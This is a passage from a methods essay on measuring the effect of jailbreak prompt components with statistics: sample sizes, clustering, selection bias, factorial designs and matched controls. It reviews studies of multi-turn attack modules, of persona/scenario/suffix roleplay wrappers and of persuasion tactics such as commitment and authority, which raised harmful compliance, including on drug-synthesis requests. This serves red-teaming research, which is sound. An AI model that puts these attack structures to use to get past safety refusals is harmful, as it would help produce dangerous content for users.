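
For a fixed number of replies, more requests are therefore always at least as good as more repeats. But good requests are scarce and take work to write. Once a researcher has used them all, repeats are the only way to gain precision, and they can help a lot. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that when two models answer the same questions, random variation in the answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. In its example of a coding test with 164 questions, two models that score around 50% must differ by about 11 points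 to be statistically distinguishable if the analyst ignores that they answered the same questions. Comparing them question by question lowers this to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang used only tests of correctness, so the balance between noise from answers and noise from questions may differ for jailbreaks.

Repeats are also needed to find out which requests a component affects, and a pilot study needs at least two per arm to estimate $T$ and $W$ separately. If the result only has to apply to the requests on the list, and not to others like them, $T$ drops out of the formula and both designs in the example have a standard error of 2.8 points.

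Miller advises against setting the model's temperature to 0 to get rid of $W$, unless temperature 0 is what the researcher wants to study, because it can bias the result or turn sampling noise into differences between requests, which repeats can't reduce. Suppose temperature 0 turned every success probability above 50% into a certain success and every lower one into a certain failure. A component that raised the probability from 10% to 40% would then appear to do nothing, and one that raised it from 45% to 55% would appear to raise it from 0% to 100%.

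### The smallest effect an experiment can detect

A test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 2.8 standard errors. In the example, that effect is 12 points with 60 requests and 10 repeats, and about 8 points with 600 requests and one repeat. Halving the smallest detectable effect takes four times as many requests.

Lists of harmful requests are often too short for detecting small effects. Kaplan used 35 requests from HarmBench, which was enough to reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points. A component's effect can easily be smaller. In the earlier example, removing the inspector from the full wrapper changed the success rate by 2 points. With the values of $T$ and $W$ above and one repeat per arm, a researcher would need about 10,000 requests to detect an effect of that size.

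A component may still matter even if an ablation finds no significant effect. Kaplan therefore reports how large a change could have gone unnoticed, using the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. If an experiment with 600 requests measured an effect of 2 points, that range would extend about 7 points either side of zero. The experimenter could then conclude that the component probably changes success by less than 7 points, but not that it has no effect.

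Kaplan also recommends a *null test*, which compares a model with itself. In a jailbreak experiment, the researcher would send the same prompts in two arms and check that the measured effect is close to zero. If it isn't, something other than the prompts differs between the arms. Kaplan's readings of one unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so it is safer to run both arms on the same server and alternate between them. Spreading the arms over weeks would add another risk, because the provider might update the model during that time.

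### Results that share a request or a wrapper

The formula assumes that the $n$ requests are independent. Six paraphrases of each of 30 questions make 180 prompts, but they give much less information than 180 unrelated questions, because a component that works on one paraphrase will probably work on the other five. Kaplan's experiments had this structure, so the analysis treated each question and its paraphrases as one unit.

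Statisticians call such a group a cluster. Let $d_i$ be the measured effect on prompt $i$ and $\bar{d}$ the average over all $n$ prompts. The clustered standard error, in a rearranged form of Miller's formula, is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(d_i-\bar{d})\Big)^2},$$

where $c$ runs over the clusters. Adding up the deviations within each cluster before squaring lets them cancel if they are unrelated, but makes them count for more if they all point the same way. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one that ignored clustering.

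Repeated replies to one request also form a cluster, so a researcher who counts ten replies to each of 60 requests as 600 independent results will usually report an interval that is too narrow. The simplest fix is to average the replies to each request first. A researcher can also use a mixed-effects model, which estimates the variation between clusters. The 2026 paper *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* shows that this model recovers the same contribution from clustering as Miller's formula if prompts are equally correlated in every cluster, an assumption that Miller's formula doesn't need.

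Prompts that share one version of the inspector passage also share the quirks of its wording. Messing's framework treats wording as a separate source of variance, whose contribution shrinks only as the number of wordings grows. If the effect varies between wordings with variance $U$, and the researcher tests $m$ wordings, wording adds roughly $U/m$ to the variance of the average effect.

Suppose the effect of the inspector has a standard deviation of 10 points across wordings, so $U = 0.01$. With 600 requests and a single wording, the standard error rises from 2.95 points to more than 10, and more requests cannot bring it below 10. With ten wordings, it is 4.3 points. A researcher who tests only one wording can still report the narrower interval, but it describes the effect of that wording, not of inspectors in general.

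The wordings must differ but keep the same meaning. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) starts from 2,000 harmless prompts and generates close paraphrases of each to find cases where a model answers one version and refuses another. It discards paraphrases that are almost identical to the original. A jailbreak researcher could apply the same check to different versions of a persona.

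### Testing many components

Kaplan compared each of 40 model versions with itself on one set of questions. The true difference was zero every time, but the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two cases, the number of false alarms expected at the 5% level. A researcher who tests 20 components that have no effect in the same way has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent.

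The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each component has to pass at 0.25%, and keeping the same chance of detecting a real effect takes nearly twice as many requests. The Holm procedure gives the same protection and is always at least as likely to detect a real effect. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the effects a study reports. It suits an early search through many components when a later experiment will check the best candidates.

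The number of tests includes every combination of component, model, judge and success criterion that the researcher examined, even if the paper reports only a few. Choosing the main comparison before collecting data avoids most of this problem. The researcher can also begin with a single test of whether any of the arms differ, such as a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which extends the paired comparison to more than two arms. A significant result does not show which arms differ, so the researcher still needs corrected follow-up tests.

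### Selection on success

Researchers often collect many jailbreak prompts, keep those that worked and then remove components to see which ones mattered. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts, each of which works 20% of the time. If a researcher tries each one once, about 200 will succeed. The researcher then removes one component, the inspector, from each of these 200 and tries them again. This time about 40 succeed, which is the same 20% rate as before.

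Removing the inspector had no effect, even though the success rate fell by 80 points, from all 200 prompts before the change to only 40 after it. If the researcher had sent the same 200 prompts again without changing them, about 40 would have succeeded as well. The prompts passed the screening by luck, and on a second attempt they succeed at their usual rate. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

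The remedy is to rerun the full prompts alongside the ablated ones, with the same number of attempts, and exclude the screening results from the comparison. Here both success rates would be near 20%, so the measured effect would be about zero.

In real collections, some prompts work more often than others, so the screening selects more effective prompts as well as lucky ones. If half the prompts work 10% of the time and half work 30%, those that pass one trial have an average success rate of 25%. Comparing their ablated versions with the screening result of 100% would still exaggerate the component's effect by 75 points. Even with a fresh baseline, the measured effect is for prompts that passed the screening, and the component may matter more or less in the others.

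Monteuuis and colleagues describe a generated prompt that worked on only five of ten attempts, although the attack had a published success rate of 80%. When they had the attack accept a prompt only after ten harmful verdicts in a row, instead of after one, the success rate in later testing rose by 12 to 30 points. Stricter screening removes many of the prompts that succeeded by chance, but the researcher still needs a fresh run of the full prompt as a baseline.

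Screening for failure causes the opposite error. A researcher may keep only the requests that the model refused when they were sent alone, and record the direct request's success rate as 0%. If each request succeeds 20% of the time, the model will refuse about 800 of 1,000, and those 800 will still succeed 20% of the time when sent again. A wrapper that has no effect would then appear to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points.

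Choosing a component because it did well in a pilot study also exaggerates its effect. Kaplan tested seven kinds of behavior in a pilot and chose two that had changed most clearly after harmful training. One of them had shifted by about 18 points in the pilot, and it shifted by 12 when Kaplan tested it with new questions. The pilot was small enough for chance alone to explain the difference, but some shrinkage is normal after this kind of selection. A researcher who picks the most promising of 20 components should likewise estimate its effect again on new requests.

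## Removing components one at a time and in every combination

In the simplest ablation, researchers remove one component from a complete jailbreak, measure the success rate, then put the component back and move on to the next. With $n$ components this takes $n+1$ versions of the prompt, so it is practical even for elaborate attacks. Comparing each reduced version with the complete one shows how much weaker the attack would be if someone blocked that component.

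Some components can only be replaced, not removed. For example, an automated attack that converses with its target can't run without the component that writes its messages. A researcher can swap in a different one, but the result then depends on the replacement as well as the original.

### Swapping the modules of multi-turn attacks

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt five published multi-turn attacks from interchangeable modules. Multi-turn attacks spread a request over a conversation in which another language model plays the user. One module sets the overall strategy, a second writes each message, a third judges the replies, and a fourth rewrites messages that failed. The last, called flow control, decides whether to continue, retry, restart or stop.

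Before swapping modules, the researchers measured how much of each attack's success came from its attempt budget and its judge, using 159 HarmBench requests and four target models. In the generous setting, each attack kept roughly the resources its inventors gave it, up to 50 exchanges with the target. In the limited setting, every attack had at most 10 exchanges and could not restart. On GPT-4o, the limited setting cut ActorBreaker's success rate from 64.8% to 30.8%. ActorBreaker normally starts again with a new plan when one fails. The success rate of Crescendo, which follows one fixed strategy, rose from 74.2% to 79.3%.

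They then counted a reply as a success only if three judges agreed. With the generous budget, the success rate of Foot-in-the-Door on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% under its own judge to 17.6% under all three. Fixing both the budget and the judges reordered the attacks on GPT-4o:

| Attack | Generous budget, own judge | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 44.7% |
| XTeaming | 87.9% | 59.8% |
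| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 19.5% |

Crescendo rose from fourth place to first. On GPT-5 it rose from last to second, behind XTeaming.

The three judges were the same model, GPT-4o, given three different sets of instructions, so they may share its mistakes. The judge also helps steer these attacks. An attack with a lenient judge may stop at a reply that the stricter judges reject, when it could have done better by continuing. Some of Foot-in-the-Door's drop may therefore come from stopping early.

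Zhang and colleagues started from Crescendo and swapped in modules from the other attacks, keeping budgets and judges fixed and using GPT-4o as the only target. They replaced the message-writing module first, then the modules for rewriting and flow control, and kept the best version at each stage. Replacing Crescendo's message writer lowered success substantially, while replacing the other two modules made a moderate difference. They conclude that message writing accounts for most of the variation in performance.

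That conclusion depends on which alternatives Zhang and colleagues tried. Crescendo and XTeaming write each message after seeing the target's last reply, whereas the other three attacks plan the whole conversation in advance, and they suggest that this may explain the gap. If all five had adapted to the replies, the choice of writer might have mattered much less. They also had to simplify some modules to make them fit together, such as by removing the ability to backtrack from Chain of Attack's flow control. Since every swap began from Crescendo or a modified version of it, a writer that did badly there might do better with its original modules.

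Removing a component can lower an attack's success much more than replacing it with a neutral version. *BreakFun* (Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas, 2025) found that removing an attack's main component cut its average success on three open models from 94% to 35%, while keeping the component's structure but making its wording neutral cut it only to 66%. The 59-point drop measures everything the component contributes, while the 28-point drop measures only what the neutral version lacks. A paper that reports one of these drops should not describe it as the other.

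### Two components that need each other

One-at-a-time removal has another problem even when every component can be removed cleanly. Suppose the direct request succeeds 2% of the time, the request with component A 10%, with component B 12%, and with both 60%.

Removing A from the full prompt lowers success from 60% to 12%, so A gets credit for 48 points. Removing B lowers it to 10%, so B gets 50. The credits total 98 points, but the full prompt gains only 58 over the direct request. Adding each component separately to the direct request undercounts the gain, with 8 points for A and 10 for B, or 18 in all.

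The gap comes from the interaction. If the two gains simply added up, the full prompt would succeed 2 + 8 + 10 = 20% of the time. It succeeds 60% of the time, so the interaction is

$$60 - 12 - 10 + 2 = 40 \text{ points}.$$

These 40 points appear only when both components are present. Removing either component loses all 40, so summing the two removal effects counts them twice (58 + 40 = 98). Adding either component alone produces none of them, so summing the two addition effects leaves them out (58 − 40 = 18).

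When components overlap, removal instead gives them too little credit. In the earlier example of the detective novel, removing the inspector caused a drop of 2 points and removing the book club a drop of 20, although the two together added 55. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) describes the extreme case, in which two parts of a neural network do the same job and either one is enough. Removing just one then has no effect, so both get zero credit. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the same failure for teams of AI agents in which every agent has a clone. A jailbreak with two redundant components could therefore show no effect when each component is removed in turn.

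A third method adds components to the prompt one at a time and credits each with the resulting change. *HyperSHAP* (2025), a paper on tuning machine-learning systems, describes ablations that work this way, switching settings one by one from a default to the final configuration. The credits always add up to the total change, but they depend on the order. If A is added first, A gets 8 points and B gets 50, whereas if B is added first, B gets 10 and A gets 48.

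The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages over all the possible orders. With $n$ components, the share of component $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\left[v(P_R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_R)\right],$$

where $R$ runs over the orders, $P_R$ is the set of components that come before $i$, and $v$ is the success rate of the prompt with a given set. A's share is (8 + 48)/2 = 28 points and B's is (10 + 50)/2 = 30, which add up to 58. Each component gets the points it earns alone plus half of the interaction. The equal split is a convention, since the four success rates contain no information about which component deserves more of a gain that needs both. For two components, the Shapley share is the same as the equally weighted average effect described earlier, which gave the inspector 18.5 points.

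### Measuring the interaction on another scale

The size of an interaction depends on whether effects are measured in percentage points or in odds (successes divided by failures). Component A raises success from 2% to 10%, which adds 8 points and multiplies the odds by about 5.4. B multiplies the odds by about 6.7. If the two components multiplied the odds independently, the full prompt would succeed about 43% of the time. Independent effects on the odds would therefore account for 23 of the 40 points of interaction, leaving 17 unexplained.

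Researchers usually take logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The log-odds interaction is

$$\ln\frac{0.60}{0.40}-\ln\frac{0.12}{0.88}-\ln\frac{0.10}{0.90}+\ln\frac{0.02}{0.98}\approx 0.70.$$

A value of 0.70 means that the odds of success with both components are about twice what the separate effects predict.

| Measure | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from the full prompt | A: 48, B: 50 points | How much would blocking this component weaken this attack? |
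| Addition to the direct request | A: 8, B: 10 points | What does the component achieve alone? |
| Shapley share | A: 28, B: 30 points | What is a fair division of the 58-point gain? |
| Interaction in points | 40 points | How many extra successes per 100 attempts come from combining the two? |
| Interaction in log-odds | 0.70 | Does the pair still do better than expected if each component multiplies the odds? |

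To decide which text to filter out of a circulating attack, a developer needs the first row. The Shapley shares are less useful here because no single change to the prompt lowers success by 28 points. If a paper reports all four success rates, readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

Interactions are also harder to measure than average effects. An interaction in percentage points is calculated by adding and subtracting four noisy success rates, while a component's average effect is half of a similar sum. If the four rates are about equally noisy and their errors are independent, the interaction's standard error is twice as large, so detecting it takes about four times as many requests as detecting an average effect of the same size.

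### Full and fractional factorial designs

An experiment has to include combinations of components to reveal interactions. Factorial designs do this, and a full factorial design tests every combination, which takes $2^K$ versions of the prompt for $K$ components that are each either present or absent. *Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (Pashley and Bind, 2019) defines the main effect of a component as the average outcome over all the combinations that include it, minus the average over all those that don't. Every reply therefore counts towards every main effect. Estimating three main effects equally precisely in three separate two-arm experiments would take three times as many replies.

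Components can also have more than two versions. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tests three versions each of a coding prompt's format, persona and urgency, in all 27 combinations. It measures interaction as the difference between the actual result and the result predicted by adding the three separate effects. The paper calls this a three-way interaction, but the formula also includes interactions between pairs, so a large value doesn't show that all three factors have to be present.

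Five components give 32 combinations, and ten give 1,024. Some combinations may make no sense as prompts, such as a rule about staying in character with no character to play. Pashley and Bind address a similar problem in health data, where few or no people may have been exposed to a particular combination of pesticides. They propose analyzing the data as if they came from a *fractional* factorial design, which tests only a chosen subset of the combinations.

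Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to the way a small language model is built and trained, using only the 16 of 32 possible combinations that had one, three or all five changes. An extra gate in the model's attention layers reduced prediction error when it was the only change, but made almost no difference on average across the 16 combinations. Someone who had only tested each change by itself on the basic model would have recommended the gate.

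Halving the experiment causes *aliasing*. Two effects are aliased if they would produce the same pattern in the tested combinations, so the researcher can't separate them. In Sengupta's design, each change's main effect is mixed with the interaction of the other four, and each interaction between two changes with the interaction of the remaining three. Sengupta ran every combination twice with different random seeds, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.996. That agreement rules out chance as the main source of the estimates, but repeating the runs doesn't remove aliasing, because both sets of estimates mix the same effects.

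*Effect Aliasing in Observational Studies* (2024) describes the art of fractional design as mixing the effects that matter with others that are probably negligible, usually complicated interactions. This works well with many components, but with only three, testing half of the combinations mixes each main effect with the interaction of the other two, and in jailbreaks that interaction may be large. A half like Sengupta's also leaves out the version with no changes and every version with exactly one change removed, so a jailbreak researcher who copied it would have no direct request as a baseline and no ordinary ablations. The full design avoids these problems and needs only 8 versions of the prompt for three components, or 16 for four.

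### Every combination of persona, scenario and suffix

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) ran a full factorial experiment on jailbreak wrappers. Their four wrappers present the request as part of an academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a security exercise or a historical case study. They divided each wrapper into a persona before the request, a scenario framing around it, and a suffix after it that specifies the task, rules and answer format. They tested four open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B) on harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. For each harmful request, they wrote a benign twin with the same topic, grammatical form and output format but no harmful goal.

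Their first comparison tested only the complete wrappers. Refusal rates ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% for direct requests, depending on the model and collection, and from 0% to 10.4% for wrapped requests, averaged over the four wrappers. But only the direct requests came with a system message (an instruction that a developer places before the conversation), so the comparison mixes the effect of adding the wrapper with the effect of dropping that message. Gemma's prompt format doesn't accept system messages, so neither condition had one on that model. Without that confound, the wrappers still reduced Gemma's refusals from 52.7% to 4.2% on AdvBench and from 41.0% to 5.9% on HarmBench.

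The factorial experiment removed the confound by treating the system message the same way in all eight combinations. It used 257 requests from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench. Language models judged the replies, whereas a keyword screen had scored most of the first comparison. These changes greatly changed some baselines. Gemma refused 52.7% of AdvBench requests sent alone in the first comparison and 98.8% in the second. Chowdhury and colleagues warn against comparing rates across the two experiments.

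For the first three models they tested, the average results were:

| Text around the request | Harmful compliance | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Suffix | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and suffix | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and suffix | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

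No single component raised harmful compliance by more than 13 points over the direct request, but every pair raised it by at least 36. Across all four models, adding the scenario to a prompt that already had the suffix raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points, and adding the suffix to a prompt that already had the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raised it by a further 12.4 points. The 95% intervals extend less than two points on either side of these estimates.

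The persona also changed how the scenario and suffix worked together. Their interaction was +35.0 points without the persona and −9.2 with it. When the persona was present, adding either one was enough to bring harmful compliance to about half, which left less for the other to add. On the log-odds scale, the interactions calculated from the three-model averages are roughly +1.3 without the persona and −0.2 with it. The negative interaction nearly disappears on this scale, but the strong positive one remains, so it is not just a product of low starting rates.

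Ordinary ablations would have missed most of this. In the three-model results, the components don't act separately. The gains from adding each one alone sum to only about 22 points, while the full wrapper gains 66.3. Removing the persona, scenario or suffix from the full wrapper lowers the gain by 14.4, 29.3 or 29.7 points, respectively. These drops sum to 73.4, which is close enough to 66.3 that a reader might think the components act separately. The totals are close because the pairs reinforce each other strongly and the third component then adds less, so the errors these two effects introduce into the sum nearly cancel. The Shapley shares are about 15 points for the persona, 24 for the scenario and 27 for the suffix.

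The same data show that a single measure of interaction can mislead. By the coding study's formula, the full wrapper beats the sum of the separate effects by about 45 points, but this surplus comes from interactions between pairs of components. The pairs exceed their predictions by 27, 21 and 34 points. Adding those surpluses to the separate effects predicts a success rate of about 118% for the full wrapper. The true three-way interaction is therefore about −37 points, at least partly because success can't exceed 100%.

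The persona's average effect over all eight combinations is about 18 points, but a fractional design would have misestimated it. If Chowdhury and colleagues had tested only the four prompts with an odd number of components, they would have estimated 26 points. The other four prompts would have given 11. Both errors come from the interaction between scenario and suffix, which an experiment with half the combinations can't separate from the persona's effect.

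### What the eight combinations leave open

As with the inspector, each of these effects comes from a whole passage, including its length and position. The suffix also asks for a detailed answer, and the judges counted a reply as harmful compliance only if it gave concrete help. The suffix may therefore raise the success rate by making answers more specific as well as by reducing refusals. The refusal rates fit this explanation. Models refused about equally often with persona and scenario (23.6%) as with scenario and suffix (23.7%), yet harmful compliance was 15 percentage points higher with scenario and suffix.

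The labels are another weak point. The judges saw the request and the reply but not the full wrapper, which partly blinded them to the condition, but nobody checked a representative sample of the final labels by hand. The judges marked 9,302 of the 58,496 replies as uncertain. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated how far the results could move if all the uncertain labels, and all those in the "other" category, were wrong in the most damaging way. Adding the scenario to the suffix would still have an effect of at least 9.9 points, and adding the suffix to the scenario would have one of at least 17.9. But the effect of the persona could be anywhere from −26.5 to +46.3 points, and either interaction could have the opposite sign. Real errors are unlikely to all fall in the most damaging direction, but these bounds don't account for mistakes in the labels that the judges were sure of.

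In later runs with two of the wrappers on AdvBench, the judges labeled between 32% and 43% of the replies to benign twins as harmful compliance when the scenario and suffix were present, depending on the model. Chowdhury and colleagues can't tell whether the wrapper led the models to produce harmful material in response to harmless requests or the judges misread ambiguous security advice. Some of the successes on harmful requests may have the same cause, and would then reflect the wrapper's subject matter more than the request.

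### Reversing a component inside the model

Chowdhury and colleagues also measured how wrappers affect the models' internal states, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They took the average difference between the states for harmful requests and for their benign twins, then measured how much of it remained when they added a wrapper. On AdvBench, in the three models that still refused some wrapped requests, wrappers that overturned a refusal left 75% to 80% of the difference at the request itself, but only 9% to 14% at the point where the answer begins. When the model went on refusing, 26% to 30% remained at that point. They call this pattern *safety-relay attenuation*. Part of the pattern arises because these models process text from left to right, so a suffix can't change the states at a request that comes before it.

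To test whether the states at the start of the answer affect behavior, they kept the prompt the same and shifted those states towards their average without a given component. When the prompt had no persona, reversing the scenario this way cut harmful compliance by 13.2 to 71.7 points, depending on the model, and reversing the suffix cut it by 10.9 to 35.0. When the prompt had a persona, the results were inconsistent. Reversing the scenario still cut harmful compliance by 68.1 points in Gemma but had almost no effect in Qwen3.

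In the prompts without a persona, reversing the scenario also raised refusals of the benign twins, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. An edit that makes a model refuse nearly everything will reduce harmful compliance whether or not it undoes the scenario's effect. A narrower edit to Llama, which replaced the output of three small parts of one layer, cut harmful compliance by 56.2 points and raised benign refusals by only 0.4. But with that wrapper, only 14.3% of Llama's replies to the benign twins were useful before the edit, so the edit could not have reduced helpfulness much.

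## Matched controls for framing, persona and length

Deleting a passage removes its meaning, length and tone together, so even a full factorial experiment can't show whether a persona works because of the character it describes. Replacing the passage gives more information because it produces a *matched control*, a prompt that resembles the treatment prompt except in the feature under test.

The right replacement for the persona in a control prompt depends on whether the claim is that this particular persona matters, that any persona would work, or that any text in the same position would work.

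### Replacing a persona in stages

Suppose the publisher switches to a newer chatbot, and the wrapper with the inspector and the book club now gets the murderer's name 52% of the time, but 30% without the forty-word inspector passage. An ordinary ablation would put the inspector's effect at 22 percentage points.

The researcher then tries two replacements of the same length. One casts the chatbot as a retired postman with the same gruff manner. The other describes how canal locks work and gives the chatbot no role. These rates are invented:

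| Version of the prompt | Success rate | Drop from the row above | What the drop measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wrapper with inspector | 52% | | |
| Postman instead of inspector | 47% | 5 points | This persona rather than another |
| Canal passage instead of a role | 33% | 14 points | Having a role |
| Nothing in its place | 30% | 3 points | Having added text |

Only 5 of the 22 points depend on the chatbot being an inspector, since a postman persona works nearly as well. An author who had tested only removing the persona might mistakenly warn developers about users who invoke the police.

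The role may explain only part of the 14-point difference. The postman passage tells the chatbot how to behave and the canal passage does not, so some of the difference may come from receiving instructions of any kind. The canal passage might also distract the chatbot, which would lower the jailbreak's success rate in that version and make the role look more important than it is. A further version with forty words of instructions about spelling and layout, but no role, would help separate these explanations.

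Small steps need large samples. Say the researcher tests 300 requests and sends each one twice per arm. Assume that the true effect of swapping the inspector for the postman has a variance of 0.04 across requests, which is a standard deviation of 20 points. At success rates of 52% and 47%, the sampling variance of single replies, added over the two arms, is at most about 0.50. The variance formula for paired comparisons then gives a standard error of

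$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04+0.50/2}{300}}\approx 0.031,$$

or 3.1 points. The 95% confidence interval for the 5-point step runs from about −1 to 11, so the experiment can't establish that the inspector does better than the postman. An 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect would take about 900 requests with two repeats. A researcher who has only 300 could send each one ten times per arm instead and get about the same precision, at the cost of 6,000 replies rather than 3,600.

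The 14-point step is more than four standard errors from zero even with 300 requests. The 3-point step would need about 2,200 requests. All of these figures are for a single wording of each passage.

### Building and checking a match

The simplest way to build a control is to change as few words of the treatment prompt as possible. The control should keep the same position for the passage, number of conversation turns, tone, and length in *tokens* (the words and pieces of words that a model processes). In an early example from 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion rewrote harmful requests in the past and future tenses and found that models answered more of the past-tense ones.

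A control prompt can match the test prompt in length and tone but still push the model in the opposite direction, which inflates the measured effect. Suppose a request succeeds 40% of the time when an expert vouches for the user, 30% when an ordinary person does, and 20% when a fool does. The expert raises the success rate by 10 percentage points over the ordinary person, but using the fool as the control doubles the measured effect to 20.

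Several checks can reveal a poor match. The researcher can ask people who don't know the experiment's purpose to rate both passages for tone, plausibility and anything else that might matter, then check whether the ratings differ only on the intended feature. The researcher can also run the direct request as an extra arm. If the control succeeds much more or less often than the direct request, the text it shares with the jailbreak prompt is affecting the model. A third check is to put harmless requests into both prompts, as Chowdhury and colleagues did with their benign twins. If the model refuses or misunderstands harmless requests more often in one version, the difference between the arms doesn't come only from how the model handles harm.

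### Seven persuasion principles

The largest experiment of this kind on refusals is *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), published in PNAS. It tested seven principles from research on how people persuade each other. For each principle, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a control "of similar length, tone, and context" that did not. They asked three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) how to make six regulated substances, running 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in all. Compliance rose from 35.3% with the controls to 51.3% with the persuasive prompts.

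The pair descriptions in this table come from the examples published for one substance, but the rates cover all three models and all six substances.

| Principle | What the persuasive prompt changes | Control | Persuasive | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous scientist asks, instead of a stranger | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Commitment | The model has already answered an easier question | 47% | 83% | 36 |
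| Liking | The user praises the model's past explanations, instead of just mentioning them | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | The user copied notes by hand, instead of photographing them | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| Scarcity | Added data fields imply that the system will soon restart | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Social proof | An added clause suggests that many students want to know | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Unity | A relative asks, instead of a stranger | 23% | 45% | 22 |

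The control for commitment is the request alone, so it also shows how often a direct request succeeds, which was 47% of the time. The persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity all succeeded less often. Across the six principles other than commitment, the persuasive prompts succeeded 46% of the time on average.

This is consistent with the 16-point rise, which compares each persuasive prompt with its own control. In most of these pairs, the setting that both prompts share seems to have made the models more cautious, and the persuasive detail then only partly offset that. Adding one of these scenes to a plain request would often have lowered the chance of an answer.

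The text shared by each pair of prompts also differs between principles. Both social proof prompts use a softer form of the question, how the model "would approach" the task, and the control succeeded more often than the direct request. Because they share this wording, it doesn't bias the 19-point rise between them. But the persuasive rates of different principles, such as 76% for social proof and 35% for authority, are weak evidence of how the principles compare.

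### How well each pair matches

The authority pair is the most closely matched. Both prompts mention the famous scientist and the stranger and differ only in which of them asks the question, so the presence of a famous name can't explain the 10-point difference.

The reciprocity pair is also closely matched, but it tests a narrow claim. The user does the model a favor in both prompts and puts more effort into it in one. The 7-point rise suggests that extra effort helps, but it doesn't show whether the favor itself does. Similarly, the social proof control already describes the topic as common in university courses, so the pair measures only the effect of adding more social proof.

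In the scarcity pair, the persuasive prompt contains fields that the control lacks. A better control would keep those fields but announce a restart in the distant future. The extra text is short, so it may not affect the result much, but with only two arms, a reader can't tell whether it does.

Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that, in the unity pair, Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with the steroid request rose from 6% when a stranger asked to 66% when a relative did. Meincke and colleagues attribute the increase to shared identity. But a stranger who walks up and asks for drug instructions is suspicious, so the control may have lowered compliance as much as the relative raised it. A third version, in which a classmate asks, would help separate these two effects.

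Commitment produced the largest rise in compliance, but its control is the worst matched. The persuasive version includes an earlier question about a related, easier substance and the model's full answer, while the control has no earlier exchange. The persuasive version therefore adds a turn, much more text, chemistry vocabulary and an example of the model complying. Any of these could raise compliance even if consistency with a past commitment had no effect. A matched control would have the model first answer an unrelated question at similar length, though separating the effects of earlier turns requires further controls. Leaving commitment out reduces the average rise from 16 points to about 12.

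Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, quotes two of the researchers, Meincke and Shapiro, as saying that a model is more likely to comply if the user cites a survey of people, but that citing a survey of AIs has no effect. These prompts would be easy to match, since they can be identical except for who answered the survey. Meincke and Shapiro give no figures for this comparison.

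### The 2025 version

In a preliminary version a year earlier, *Call Me A Jerk*, the same group (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated anesthetic. They used the same seven principles and ran 1,000 conversations per condition, 28,000 in total. Compliance rose from 33.3% without a principle to 72.0% with one.

The controls in that study were far from neutral. Across the seven control prompts, compliance with the anesthetic request ranged from 0.7% for the bare request to 99.9% for the liking control, in which the user praises humans in general, asks for a favor and says that the question is about chemistry. When the user praised the model instead, the rate was 99.6%. This comparison can't show whether flattery works on the anesthetic request, because the control had already brought compliance almost to its maximum.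 Something in the text around the praise was enough to make the model comply almost every time, and the study was not designed to identify what it was.

Two other controls contained a possible reason to refuse. For authority, the person vouching for the user was a famous AI developer or, in the control, someone with no knowledge of AI. For social proof, the user said that 92% of language models had complied with a similar request or, in the control, 8%. The social proof prompts match closely in length because only a number changes, but the 8% figure may itself discourage compliance, so the difference between them may not measure the effect of social proof compared with none. Neither control produced less compliance than the bare request on either task, but other text in the same prompts may have raised compliance. Finding out whether the 8% figure or the person's lack of AI knowledge lowered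 it would require versions of the prompts without those details.

The average rise in compliance fell from 39 points in the 2025 study to 16 in the 2026 study. Meincke and colleagues suggest that the earlier rise was larger because the model was smaller and had no reasoning step, and because one of the requests, the insult, was easier. The insult can't be the main reason, because compliance with the anesthetic request alone rose by 38 points. But that request may also have been easier than the six in the later study, and the prompts and scoring changed too. With so many differences, the two averages don't measure how much more resistant the newer models are.

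### What a few wordings and six substances can support

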